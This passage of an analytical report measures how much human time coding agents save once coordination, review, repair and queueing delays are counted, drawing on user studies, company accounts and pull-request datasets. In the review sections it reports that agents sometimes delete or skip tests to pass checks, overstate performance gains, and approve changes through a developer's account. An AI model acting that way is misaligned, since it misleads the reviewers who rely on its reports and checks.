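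Participants usually started a second session to avoid sitting idle while the first one ran, but this left them little rest. One, who ran five or six sessions at a time, reported "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took extra work. They often missed questions and errors, and would return to a session to find it had been stuck for some time.

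Finding separable tasks was also a problem. Eleven of the 14 split up their work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. One who had let agents overlap in the same code base found that reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one at a time would have. Seven kept written logs of the decisions made in each session, and ten arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance.

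Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot around these habits. Its planning screen reads the tickets (written task descriptions) and the code, warns when two tasks would change the same file or one depends on another, and proposes which agent should do what. A logger summarises each session. A dashboard shows what every agent is doing and flashes when one has a question, hits an error or stalls.

Sixteen developers then tried ParallelPilot, 15 of whom rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at parallel work. Each worked on two small applications, a dating app and a shopping app, with six tickets and 20 minutes for each app. They used ParallelPilot for one and ordinary GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for the other. With Copilot, they could still open several sessions, plan with the assistant and take notes. The researchers varied the order and which tool was used for which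 application.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Participants who finished all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Minutes on task | 16.33 | 13.76 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents (rating, 1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Sense of switching context instead of progressing (1–7) | 3.81 | 2.25 |
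| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31, not a significant change |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13, not a significant change |

Tickets per minute rose by 63%. Participants were at the screen throughout, so the averages imply that human time per ticket fell from roughly 3.9 minutes to 2.4. The peak number of agents each person ran at once rose by about one. Participants felt they switched context less, but the researchers didn't report a count of actual switches.

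The 63% figure is probably too high for people who already work well with parallel agents. Those who finished all six tickets in both conditions took 15.87 minutes without the tool and 12.43 with it, which is 22% less time, or about 28% more tickets per minute. This group has at most eight people, and it includes only those who could finish without the tool. But six of the eight participants who used ParallelPilot first said they later applied what they had learned in the Copilot condition, which would have made the tool look less useful than it was.

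Without ParallelPilot, the same group spent 27% of their time planning before they launched the first agent. With it, they spent 25%. The time before and after that launch both got shorter, so the tool seems to have helped with planning as well as monitoring. But the experiment tested the whole tool, including a language model that did part of the planning, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the dashboard and how much from having a model work out which tasks conflict.

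It makes sense that the tool did not improve control, because a flashing card shows that an agent needs an answer, but the developer still has to understand the code to give a good one. When asked which condition made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose Copilot alone. Some felt that they understood less with the tool. Two explained that checking each session by hand had refreshed their memory of it, and another said they were less likely to inspect the work closely when the plan prompted them to keep going.

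Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators had a similar problem. One of the four displays predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes to relieve them. The operators who used it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help. ParallelPilot's users avoided this because they got much better at noticing when agents needed them, but an overview can still draw attention away from the work itself.

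A 20-minute block is long enough to show that coordination takes time and that software can reduce it, but not what happens when a developer returns to a session after lunch or the next day and has forgotten why the agent chose its approach. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their short blocks may underestimate the time it takes to recover context. The six-ticket limit may also have hidden some of the tool's benefit, because people who finished early had nothing left to do.

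A bigger omission is that participants didn't have to review code, manage pull requests or merge anything. The researchers checked only that reported completions matched changes in the code. If each ticket had needed five more minutes of review that the developer couldn't do while waiting for agents, human time per ticket would have been 8.9 minutes without the tool and 7.4 with it. The gain in throughput would have shrunk from 63% to about 20%.

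People can also stay with the same task while they wait for an agent. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) tested Sidecar, an interface that gives people something relevant to look at while an agent runs, and found that they spent less time away from the agent's tab. Each participant had only one task, so the study doesn't show whether this is a better use of the time than starting a second agent.

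### Background agents and time per accepted change

Background agents remove much of the switching between sessions. In the fan-out model, N gets much longer, and I shrinks to the time it takes to write the request and deal with the result. Several companies have described working this way. None reports human minutes per accepted change, but some give enough detail to estimate it roughly.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed Codex agents that produced about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests, or 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Assuming an eight-hour day, each merged pull request took about 2.3 hours of an engineer's time.

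That figure covers everything the engineers did, including building the tests, tools and documentation that the agents relied on. The changes were also large, averaging about 670 lines of the final code base per pull request. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long, but he doesn't explain how he arrived at this.

Merged code had also received less human review than in most companies, because human review was optional and agents did most of the reviewing. As output grew, people's capacity to test the product became the bottleneck. For a while, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code the agents had written. If they were merging at their average rate in that period, eight hours of cleanup for every 17.5 pull requests comes to about 27 minutes per pull request. They later wrote their standards down as rules and had background agents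 look for violations and propose fixes, most of which a person could review in under a minute.

The rate seems to have risen about fourfold since then. Lopopolo's own article gives a starting rate of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Tessl, a company that sells tools for reviewing agent-written code, interviewed Lopopolo at a 2026 conference and gives a later figure of 70 per week, or one every 34 minutes in a 40-hour week. Tessl, however, gives the starting rate as 3.5 a week, which would make the increase twentyfold.

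Kotliarskyi and colleagues, also at OpenAI, responded to the three-to-five-session limit by building Symphony, a system that assigns an agent to every open ticket on a team's task board. It restarts agents that crash or stall, and waits to start a task until the tasks it depends on are finished. People write the tickets and review the results. On some teams, merged pull requests rose by 500% in the first three weeks.

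If those teams worked the same hours as before, human time per merged change fell to a sixth. But the article gives this result only for "some teams", presumably those with the most striking results, and much of the work may be new. Engineers began to file speculative tickets because trying an idea now took so little effort, and product managers and designers could file requests too. This is task substitution, so the extra changes may be worth less than the earlier ones. People also could no longer correct an agent partway through, and some results completely failed to do what was asked. Engineers still work with Codex directly on problems that are ambiguous or need strong judgement.

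Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change in the Codex code base without AI. On a small but growing share of the days that contributors worked, one person's changes added up to more than 24 hours of estimated unaided work. This suggests large gains on those days, but the comparison leaves out any time other people spent reviewing the changes.

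Stripe, the payments company, kept human review for everything. Stripe's *Minions*, published in February 2026, describes unattended agents that typically start from a chat message and attempt a task in one go. They produced over 1,000 merged pull requests a week, a figure Stripe soon raised to over 1,300. Stripe wants agents that don't need watching because, it says, developer attention is one of its scarcest resources. It doesn't say how long the reviews take. 1,300 reviews would take about 108 hours a week at five minutes each, or about 540 hours at the 25 minutes each in the earlier example, which is full-time work for 13 or 14 people.

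## Reviewing and repairing what an agent has produced

The 25 minutes per review in the Stripe estimate was an assumption, and few studies have timed reviews of agents' work. Most of the evidence comes from public pull requests, which don't record reading time.

### What a reviewer has to establish

A reviewer has to check that a change does what was requested, that it breaks nothing else and that other people will be able to maintain it. For the sentence splitter, the reviewer can do the first check in a minute by running the function on "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" and seeing whether it returns one sentence. The project's existing tests cover much of the second check. The third needs judgement, because new code can pass the tests and still duplicate something the library already has.

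Another function from the same library cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a version that passed all the tests the human author had written for the task, but METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make it fit to merge. The agent's version was longer than the human one, checked its inputs unnecessarily, ignored an existing function that counts characters, and lacked adequate tests and documentation of its own.

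Some features of agents' work make it easier to check. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) found in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* that agents' pull requests changed the code's structure less often than people's did, and simple changes take less effort to follow. An agent can also run the tests and describe its work before anyone reviews it.

Other features of agents' work make it harder to review. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* says that an agent has no information about a team's past failures or operating limits unless someone has written them down in the repository. The guide warns of agents that delete or skip tests to get a change through the automatic checks, and of code that passes every test and is still wrong. Tidy code can also mislead reviewers. The guide cites research in which agents' code contained more redundancy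 than people's, yet reviewers felt better about approving it. The person who launched an agent may not know why it made an odd choice, which a colleague who had written the code could usually explain.

GitHub suggests a ten-minute review routine. The reviewer spends the first few minutes classifying the change and looking for weakened checks and duplicated functions, then about three minutes tracing the most important path through the code from input to output. The reviewer spends the last two minutes on security and on asking for a test that fails without the change. GitHub sells a coding agent, and nobody has shown that ten minutes is enough. A review this short has to be selective, since the reviewer traces only one path.

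### Acceptance and decision times

The largest public record of agents' code changes is AIDev, a dataset that Li and colleagues released in July 2025. They searched the code-hosting site GitHub for signs that an agent had written a pull request, such as a branch name beginning with "codex/", a bot account as the author or a line crediting Claude as co-author. The dataset omits agents' work that carries none of these signs. The first release contained 456,535 pull requests from five agents. About 90% came from OpenAI's Codex, which had been available for just over five weeks.

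Later studies mostly use a larger release and keep only projects with at least 100 stars, which are bookmarks by GitHub users and a rough sign of popularity. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) covers 33,596 such pull requests, of which maintainers had merged 71.5%, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same sample and counts how many changes were merged within a minute of opening. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 closed pull requests from agents in Python projects, up to November 2025.

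| Agent | Merged, all popular projects (Nachuma and Zibran) | Median time to a decision (Nachuma and Zibran) | Merged within a minute (Dao and colleagues) | Merged, closed requests in Python projects (Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | Under 1 hour | 42.9% | 90% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 9 hours | 1.0% | 38% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13 hours | 0.1% | 69% |

The overall merge rate mostly reflects Codex, which accounts for about two thirds of the sample. Without Codex, the rate would be about 50%. The other agents' rates depend heavily on which pull requests a study counts. Copilot's rate rises from 43% to 69% in the Python data, partly because that study left out open requests, of which Copilot had an unusually large share.

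These results can't be used to rank the agents, because AIDev doesn't distinguish between a developer who merges a change they asked Codex to make in their own project and an outsider who sends strangers an unrequested change. The merge rate is also a poor estimate of p, the chance of acceptance in the time balance, because maintainers may have altered a change before merging it.

Nearly all the merges within a minute came from Codex. The median change in this group was 68 lines, too many to read and test in a minute. Either the developer had already looked at the code in another program before opening the pull request, or nobody reviewed it. In the first case, the time to merge leaves out all the time spent on review.

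### More comments, but fewer from people

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that agents' pull requests on GitHub were merged several times faster than people's. Whether they also attracted fewer comments depends on whose comments are counted.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same AIDev projects. Dividing their comment totals by the number of reviewed pull requests gives these rates:

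| Comments per 100 reviewed pull requests | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 338 | 274 |
| Comments by people | 93 | 121 |
| Comments by people, excluding commands to agents and other automatic tools | 61 | 113 |

Agents' changes drew about 23% more comments, but other agents wrote most of them. People wrote 23% fewer comments, and about a quarter of those were instructions, such as telling an agent to fix a failed check. Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and one of their comment categories includes both criticism and remarks such as "thanks". Still, a rise in comments is weak evidence that reviewers are working harder.

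*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when the code came from AI. This doesn't contradict the previous finding, since a reviewer can go back and forth more often and write less each time. A round may take thirty seconds or an hour, so the 11.8% can't be converted into minutes.

Dao and colleagues tried to predict which pull requests would need the most attention, using only what is known when they open, such as the number of changed lines and the file types. They defined effort as the number of reviews and comments, and labelled the top 20% as high-effort. Their model, trained on older pull requests and tested on newer ones, ranked a high-effort request above an ordinary one about 96% of the time, compared with 93% using size alone.

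The result was weaker for projects the model had not seen, at 83% for the full model and 65% for size alone. A project would therefore do better to train such a model on its own history. In the main test, a maintainer who looked only at the 20% of requests with the highest predicted effort would have caught 69% of the high-effort ones.

This could help a team decide who should review what, but the measure is seriously flawed because it counts a large, risky change that somebody merged unread as low-effort, since nobody commented on it. A model trained on such cases predicts which changes people will discuss, and those are not always the ones that need discussion.

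Some of reviewers' attention is wasted because agents sometimes fail to respond to feedback, a problem Dao and colleagues call ghosting. Under their strict definition, ghosting means that a pull request was rejected and had no new commit for more than 14 days after human feedback. This happened in 3.8% of cases overall and 10% for Codex. GitHub advises reviewers who receive a large pull request without a plan to ask for a plan or a smaller change before they spend time on it.

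### How many changes go unreviewed

Two 2026 studies appear to differ on how often agents' pull requests go unreviewed. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 toward about 14% by early 2026, which is the steady rate for people's pull requests.

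The studies define unreviewed pull requests differently, and adjusting for one of the differences widens the gap. The 61% covers pull requests that neither a person nor an agent reviewed. Counting only reviews by people, as Agarwal and colleagues did, raises the figure in the AIDev sample to 84%. Duma and colleagues also counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed, although someone may have approved them silently, and they included rejected and open requests as well as merged ones.

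The mix of projects explains much more. Duma and colleagues give separate figures for projects that also appear in AIDev's sample of human pull requests. Subtracting these from the totals gives the figures for the remaining projects.

| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Some recorded human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents', all projects | 33,596 | 61% | 16% |
| Agents', projects also in the human sample | 9,616 | 29% | 30% |
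| Agents', remaining projects | 23,980 | 74% | 10% |
| People's, projects also in the human sample | 5,574 | 35% | 31% |

Within the shared projects, agents' changes went unreviewed slightly less often than people's, and people got involved in both at almost the same rate. The high overall figure comes from the other projects. These are probably smaller on average, since the first AIDev release took its human sample only from projects with more than 500 stars. A project with one active developer may have nobody else to review changes.

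Pooling pull requests across projects gives the busiest projects the most weight. Suppose nine projects each receive 10 pull requests from agents and leave one unreviewed, while a tenth receives 910 and leaves 600 unreviewed. The pooled rate is then 61% of all 1,000 pull requests, although the median project leaves only 10% of its own unreviewed.

Agarwal and colleagues plotted both the pooled rate and the median project's rate, so the fall they describe isn't just a result of averaging by project. The dates matter because about two thirds of the pull requests behind the 61% came from Codex in the first months after its launch in May 2025, whereas Agarwal and colleagues followed projects into 2026. They suggest that developers were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked, then began to treat it much like anyone else's.

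Part of the fall in the no-review rate could also come from changes in how agents submit work. When Devin opens a pull request from its own bot account, the developer who launched Devin can approve the request, and GitHub records a review. When an agent works through the developer's account, GitHub doesn't let that developer approve the request, so an equally careful reading may go unrecorded. A shift from developers' accounts to bot accounts would therefore lower the no-review rate even if nobody read more code.

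A recorded review may not be independent. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers became more lenient with agents over time, approving more and commenting less. This could happen even as projects adopt stricter review rules.

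The 61% figure therefore describes agents' public pull requests in 2025 fairly well overall, but it is a poor guide to an established project today. For merged changes in 2026, the figure near 14% is the better estimate, though many of the reviewers had requested the change themselves.

### What a fast merge can mean

Some fast merges involve easy work. Dao and colleagues found that changes merged within a minute had a median of 68 changed lines, compared with 104 for the rest, and touched critical configuration files less often (7.1% compared with 18.4%). That difference in size is far too small to explain why the decisions took a minute rather than hours.

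Trust may explain some of it. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 changes that agents made to try to make software faster or less wasteful. Acceptance rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's record in the project, and from 33% to 84% with the project's earlier merge rate for other agent pull requests. The study found no comparable difference in the tests, descriptions or measurements that came with the changes. A maintainer who has merged many good changes from an agent has some reason to read the next one faster, but a project that merges everything would show the same pattern.

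Qi and colleagues describe a case in which Devin submitted a change to the scheduling software Cal.com and reported that it made a function 85 times faster. Within three minutes, a maintainer suggested a stricter limit for the accompanying performance test. A second maintainer approved the change about an hour later, and the first maintainer merged it. Two people had looked at the code, more than for many changes, but nobody reported repeating the measurement.

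It is often worth repeating an agent's performance measurements. Qi and colleagues tested 30 merged changes and found that 18 delivered the promised improvement. Three improved performance by less than the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Among rejected changes, only 6 of 23 claims were confirmed. Maintainers may therefore have been filtering out some of the false claims, but the researchers chose and tested the two groups differently.

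A short time to merge can mean a careful review, a justified shortcut or no review at all, so by itself it isn't a reason to lower the estimate of R, the review time in the time balance.

### What reviewers report, and what Meta timed

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes 786 pull requests merged over twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a small London startup that builds credit-analysis software. At least 657 involved agents. Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions at once, and two other engineers reviewed most of the results.

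The company's approval records are weak evidence of human effort. From October 3, all 263 merges into the main code base, apart from routine updates by a bot, had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had made the decision himself in some of these cases and left it to the agent in others, but he kept no record of which.

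Manji therefore asked the two engineers what they actually did. Asked to rate the statement that they had read and understood every changed line, one gave it 3 out of 5 and the other gave it 4. The first engineer usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (a diff shows what has changed). This engineer's agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review, and the engineer then checked their findings and decided what to post. The second engineer checked the tests the agent had written and looked for needless complexity.

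They gave the same scores, 3 and 4, to the statement that reviewing agents' work takes the same effort as reviewing a colleague's. The first engineer's effort had moved from reading code to making decisions, such as whether to block a change or open a separate issue. Reapproving a change after a routine update took almost no effort.

Both engineers said that review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff. In one case the automatic checks had passed, but when the first engineer ran a test five times, it failed three times. A person who reviews an agent's list of findings instead of the code can miss any problem the agent missed.

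The engineers' accounts gave a median of 6.5 approvals on days when they approved anything. A reviewer who did nothing else for eight hours could spend at most 74 minutes on each. The study didn't measure the actual time, but it must be much lower, because both engineers also wrote code and some approvals were nearly automatic. Only two people responded, and both worked for the author, so their answers illustrate how reviewing can change but not how common the change is.

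Meta has timed reviewers directly, though for a narrower kind of AI output. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that proposes code changes in response to reviewers' comments. The tool is meant to save time for the person who wrote the code. In a randomized trial in October and November 2024, the researchers measured how long reviewers spent on the review page with and without these suggestions.

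Reviewers' viewing time rose by 6.7% according to the results table, or 5.5% according to the text. The team found that reviewers were checking the AI's suggestions, although nobody had asked them to. The team then collapsed the suggestions on the reviewer's screen while still showing them to the author. In a second trial, viewing time was 1.2% higher than without the tool, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

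In a 25-minute review, 6.7% is less than two minutes. But the trial shows that AI output can take a person's time just by being visible, and that a tool can save one person effort while adding to another's. Maddila and colleagues tested fixes by GPT-4o, now an old model, on changes that developers had submitted, so the percentage is not evidence of how long people need to review a whole change by a current agent.

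### How much repair is left

METR's 2025 study tested an agent on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the human-written tests in 38% of attempts. METR staff then examined one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found that none was ready to merge. The agent's code for one of the 18 tasks, a stdlib function, needed 15 minutes of repair.

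They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to repair each of the 15 attempts. For the four that passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had faults in their documentation, and three had faults in their formatting. Each fault might be quick to fix, but every attempt had at least three kinds of fault.

No attempt was acceptable as it stood, so p is zero in the time balance and the expected time is D + W + R + F. If direction, waiting and review take 40 minutes, as in the earlier example, an average attempt with 42 minutes of repair takes 82 minutes, 4 more than the unaided time of 78. An attempt that passes the tests takes 66 minutes, which saves 12 minutes if the task was of average length.

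The repair times are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code. They could also see the finished human version, which a developer doing the repair would not have. The two projects have unusually strict standards, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old.

METR (2026) followed up with better judges and newer models. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to score agents' fixes for real software issues. All the agents' changes in the main analysis had passed those tests.

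The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. This shows how much acceptance depends on who is reviewing. METR adjusted for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 68%. Even then, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' test-passing changes.

Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to solve the original problem. Research cited in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found similar concerns in comments on agents' public pull requests, including documentation, style, testing and security. Passing tests is therefore not enough evidence to answer the three questions a reviewer faces, including whether the change does what was requested.

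A rejection in this study doesn't mean a person would have to do the task again. The agents had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments. In normal use, a reviewer could ask the agent to add the missing documentation, and would then only need to write a short prompt and take a second look. The maintainers recorded how long each review took and how long the task would have taken them from scratch, but METR didn't publish those times. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share of rejected changes may well be lower today.

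Changes that get merged often need human work first. Qi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Watanabe and colleagues in which maintainers merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but people revised nearly half of those before they were merged. The finding covers one agent at an early stage and doesn't include how long the revisions took.

Even short revisions would reduce the time saved. If half of the accepted changes in the earlier example needed another 20 minutes of human revision, the expected time would rise from 76 minutes to 83 and the saving fall from 44 minutes to 37.

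## When changes arrive faster than people can review them

A change that takes 25 minutes to review can still wait days if the reviewer has many others to read first. Agents can create such a backlog quickly because they can write more changes while the time people have for review stays the same.

### How a few more changes become a long wait

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for the average time between a change's arrival and the end of its review:

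Average time in the system = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of changes a team can review per day when it always has work to do, and λ is the number that arrive per day. For a team that can review ten changes a day, the formula gives these results:

| Arrivals per day | Average time from arrival to end of review | Share of review capacity in use |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a day | 80% |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 95% |
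| 12 | No stable average: the backlog grows by 2 changes a day | 100% |

Each review takes a tenth of a day in every row. When arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5 a day, total review work rises by 19%, but the time from a change's arrival to the end of its review quadruples. A long delay is therefore poor evidence of how much effort a review takes. With 12 arrivals a day, 40 changes are waiting after 20 working days, and clearing them would take the team four days if nothing new arrived.

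The formula assumes that changes arrive at random, that a single reviewer (or a team working as one) takes them in order, and that most reviews are short while a few are very long. It also assumes constant arrival and review rates, and that nobody withdraws a change. The wait before review would be half as long if every review took the same amount of time, but longer than the formula predicts if agents worked overnight and delivered ten changes at nine in the morning.

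Larger changes take longer to review, which lowers μ, so they can overload reviewers even if the number of pull requests stays the same. If each review takes 20% longer, capacity falls from 10 changes a day to 8.3. With eight arrivals a day, the average time a change spends waiting and in review rises from half a day to three days. If each review takes 25% longer, capacity only equals arrivals and the queue never stabilizes.

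Real reviewers also react to the queue. They may work late, write less code of their own or skim the changes, and authors may abandon changes that have waited too long. A backlog therefore seldom grows indefinitely, but it can stay short because the team is reviewing poorly.

### What company records show

Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, used its customers' records for a 2025 study of over 10,000 developers. High AI use was associated with 98% more merged pull requests and 91% longer review times, according to Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*.

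Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* covers 22,000 developers over about two years. For each team, it compares the two quarters with the lowest AI use to the two with the highest. Merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%, the median wait for a first review by 156.6%, and the median time in review by 441.5%. Faros warns against treating the two studies as a trend, because they cover different sets of companies.

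All these times are elapsed times, so they include waiting. The 2026 figures come mainly from task boards, where a task usually stays "in review" until somebody moves it. Faros suggests that reviewers are working harder to bring poor code up to standard. That may be true, but its timings can't confirm it because they don't separate reviewing from waiting. In the example above, a 16% rise in arrivals, from 8 to 9.3 a day, would nearly triple the average time, from half a day to 1.4 days, even if each review took no longer than before.

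Faros also gives percentages without the underlying hours. A rise of 441.5% could take a team from 30 minutes to 2.7 hours, or from one day to more than five. The comparison has no control group. AI use generally grew over the period, so the high-use quarters tend to be the later ones, and anything else that changed in the meantime affects the result. Faros reported only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so its list leaves out whatever stayed the same.

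Pull requests merged with no review from either a person or an agent rose by 31.3%. Faros doesn't make clear whether this is a rise in their number or in their share of all merged pull requests. If it is their number, growth in total merges would account for about half of the rise. In public projects, the share of agents' merged changes that no person had reviewed fell between mid-2025 and early 2026, so companies and public projects may be moving in opposite directions.

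LinearB, which sells measurement and automated review tools, measures the wait before a review separately from the review itself. Its *AI in software development* draws on 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. The times below are 75th percentiles, so a quarter of pull requests took longer.

| Pull request | Median size | Wait before review | Time in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened by an agent | 89 lines | 17.6 hours | 6.4 hours |
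| Written by a developer with AI help | 96 lines | 8.3 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Written without substantial AI help | 26 lines | 3.4 hours | 4.2 hours |

Both time columns measure elapsed time, not effort. In the table, agents' pull requests spent about 50% longer in review than those written without AI, although LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) advertises that reviewers get through AI pull requests twice as fast once they start. Only the pull requests that developers wrote with AI help moved through review faster, and a short review of a large change may be superficial.

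CircleCI, which sells a service that builds and tests code automatically, looks at a later stage. Developers usually work on a feature branch, a separate copy of the code, and merge it into the main branch when it is ready. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) compares the number of automated runs on each kind of branch in September 2025 with the number a year earlier.

| Level of activity | Runs on feature branches | Runs on the main branch |
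|---|---|---|
| Median team | +15.2% | −6.8% |
| 90th percentile | +49.3% | +1.0% |
| 95th percentile | +85.1% | +26.2% |

CircleCI concludes that most teams write more code but struggle to review, test and merge it. Its data don't include review times or human effort. *More code, less delivery*, a critique of the report, points out that the runs CircleCI counts aren't releases or finished features. An agent that starts the tests after every small edit would add runs on feature branches without adding changes for people to review. A team that merged fewer but larger changes would have fewer runs on the main branch while delivering as much code as before.

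The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025), from Google's research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. It found that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who used AI more tended to report being more effective but having less stable software releases (quoted in RedMonk, 2025). Higher AI use was also associated with higher throughput, which was not true a year earlier. These results are self-reported and do not measure waiting or review effort.

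*The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), the latest report from Google's DORA, is a guide to estimating financial returns rather than a new survey. It warns of a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking generated code. As an illustration, it describes a developer who produces code faster, but whose work then waits in a growing queue for manual security review. The report doesn't measure how common this problem is.

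*Balancing AI tensions* (Baolin and Harvey) reports on an analysis of 1,110 written survey answers from Google engineers in the third quarter of 2025. Engineers said they wrote code faster but spent some of the saved time checking it, and the author's time savings often meant extra work for the reviewer. The analysis groups comments by theme and doesn't count hours.

Atlassian, which makes the task-tracking software Jira, found a similar shift in its 2026 survey. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. Only 28% of respondents said their work had clearly less friction than before AI.

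### Whether review is the bottleneck

A bottleneck is the stage where more capacity would raise the output of the whole process. The most direct test would be to give some teams more review time and see whether they delivered more, but none of these sources reports such a test. Their evidence for a bottleneck is longer waits, which can occur even while output grows. The team in the example completes 9.5 changes a day instead of 8, although each one takes four times as long. Review limits the team's output only once changes arrive as fast as the team can review them.

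Faros's own figures suggest that work slowed outside review too. Average time in progress rose by 225.2% per task, slightly more than the 199.6% rise in average time in review. The number of tasks in progress with no activity for a week rose by 26%, and developers worked on 67.4% more pull requests per day. Developers seem to be starting more work than they can finish, a problem that extra reviewers would only partly solve.

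Testing also causes delays. The average time in quality assurance, where testers check the finished work, rose by 33.7% in Faros's data. In CircleCI's 2025 data, only 70.8% of runs on the main branch succeeded, and the typical team took 72 minutes to get a failed run passing again, 13% longer than a year earlier. CircleCI calculates that a team making five main-branch changes a day loses 250 more hours a year if its success rate falls from 90% to 70% and each failure takes an hour to resolve. The branch is broken during those hours, but people may spend some of them on other work.

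The waiting times LinearB measured may reflect teams' priorities more than their capacity. Reviewers started within 3.4 hours on three quarters of the pull requests written without AI, so many teams evidently had time for changes they wanted. LinearB suggests that agents' changes wait because nobody clearly owns them and because people often give agents low-priority tasks. Teams merged only 32.7% of AI pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of those written without AI. If many of the unmerged AI pull requests were never worth merging, teams should not have requested them, and reviewing them faster would only have meant rejecting them sooner.

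Delays can also come before anyone writes code. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code takes about 25% to 35% of software development time. Doubling the speed of writing and testing would save only 12.5% to 17.5% of the total time, even if every reviewer were available. The remaining work includes finding out what users need, which generating more code doesn't speed up.

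Some teams have increased their output considerably. In a July 2026 update, CircleCI reported that the 20 organisations with the most main-branch runs had increased them by 72% in a year. These organisations also needed fewer feature-branch runs for each main-branch run, 1.28 instead of 1.62. The median team's main-branch activity was flat, but its success rate had recovered to 76.7%. In Faros's data, developers completed 66.2% more epics (large features that take several weeks or more).

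These results show that some teams can deliver more even when review is slow. They don't show that the queues stayed short, because CircleCI didn't measure them and Faros found longer ones. The top 20 were also selected for their high volume, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary team could achieve.

*Agentic Code Review* argues that the evidence is stronger because organisations with competing commercial interests have found the same pattern. But the vendors also share an interest, because they all sell products for the stages around or after writing code. LinearB, which sells review automation, says the bottleneck is review, while CircleCI, which sells testing, says it is testing. Faros blames code that is not ready for review and recommends giving agents better context and controls. Its report ends by promoting its own system for running engineering with AI.

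The longer waits are probably real, because they appear in two separate sets of company records and fit what engineers describe. It is much less certain that review is the main constraint for most teams. A team can learn more by checking its own records to see whether its reviewers are busy all day, whether urgent changes also wait, and how long approved changes take to reach users.

### Getting more out of the same reviewers

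Many companies now have an AI system review each change before a person does. Faros found that agents reviewed 25% of pull requests in its 2026 data, up from none in its previous study. This saves human reviewers time if the agent finds faults they would otherwise have had to look for, but it adds to their work if they have to read and dismiss unhelpful comments.

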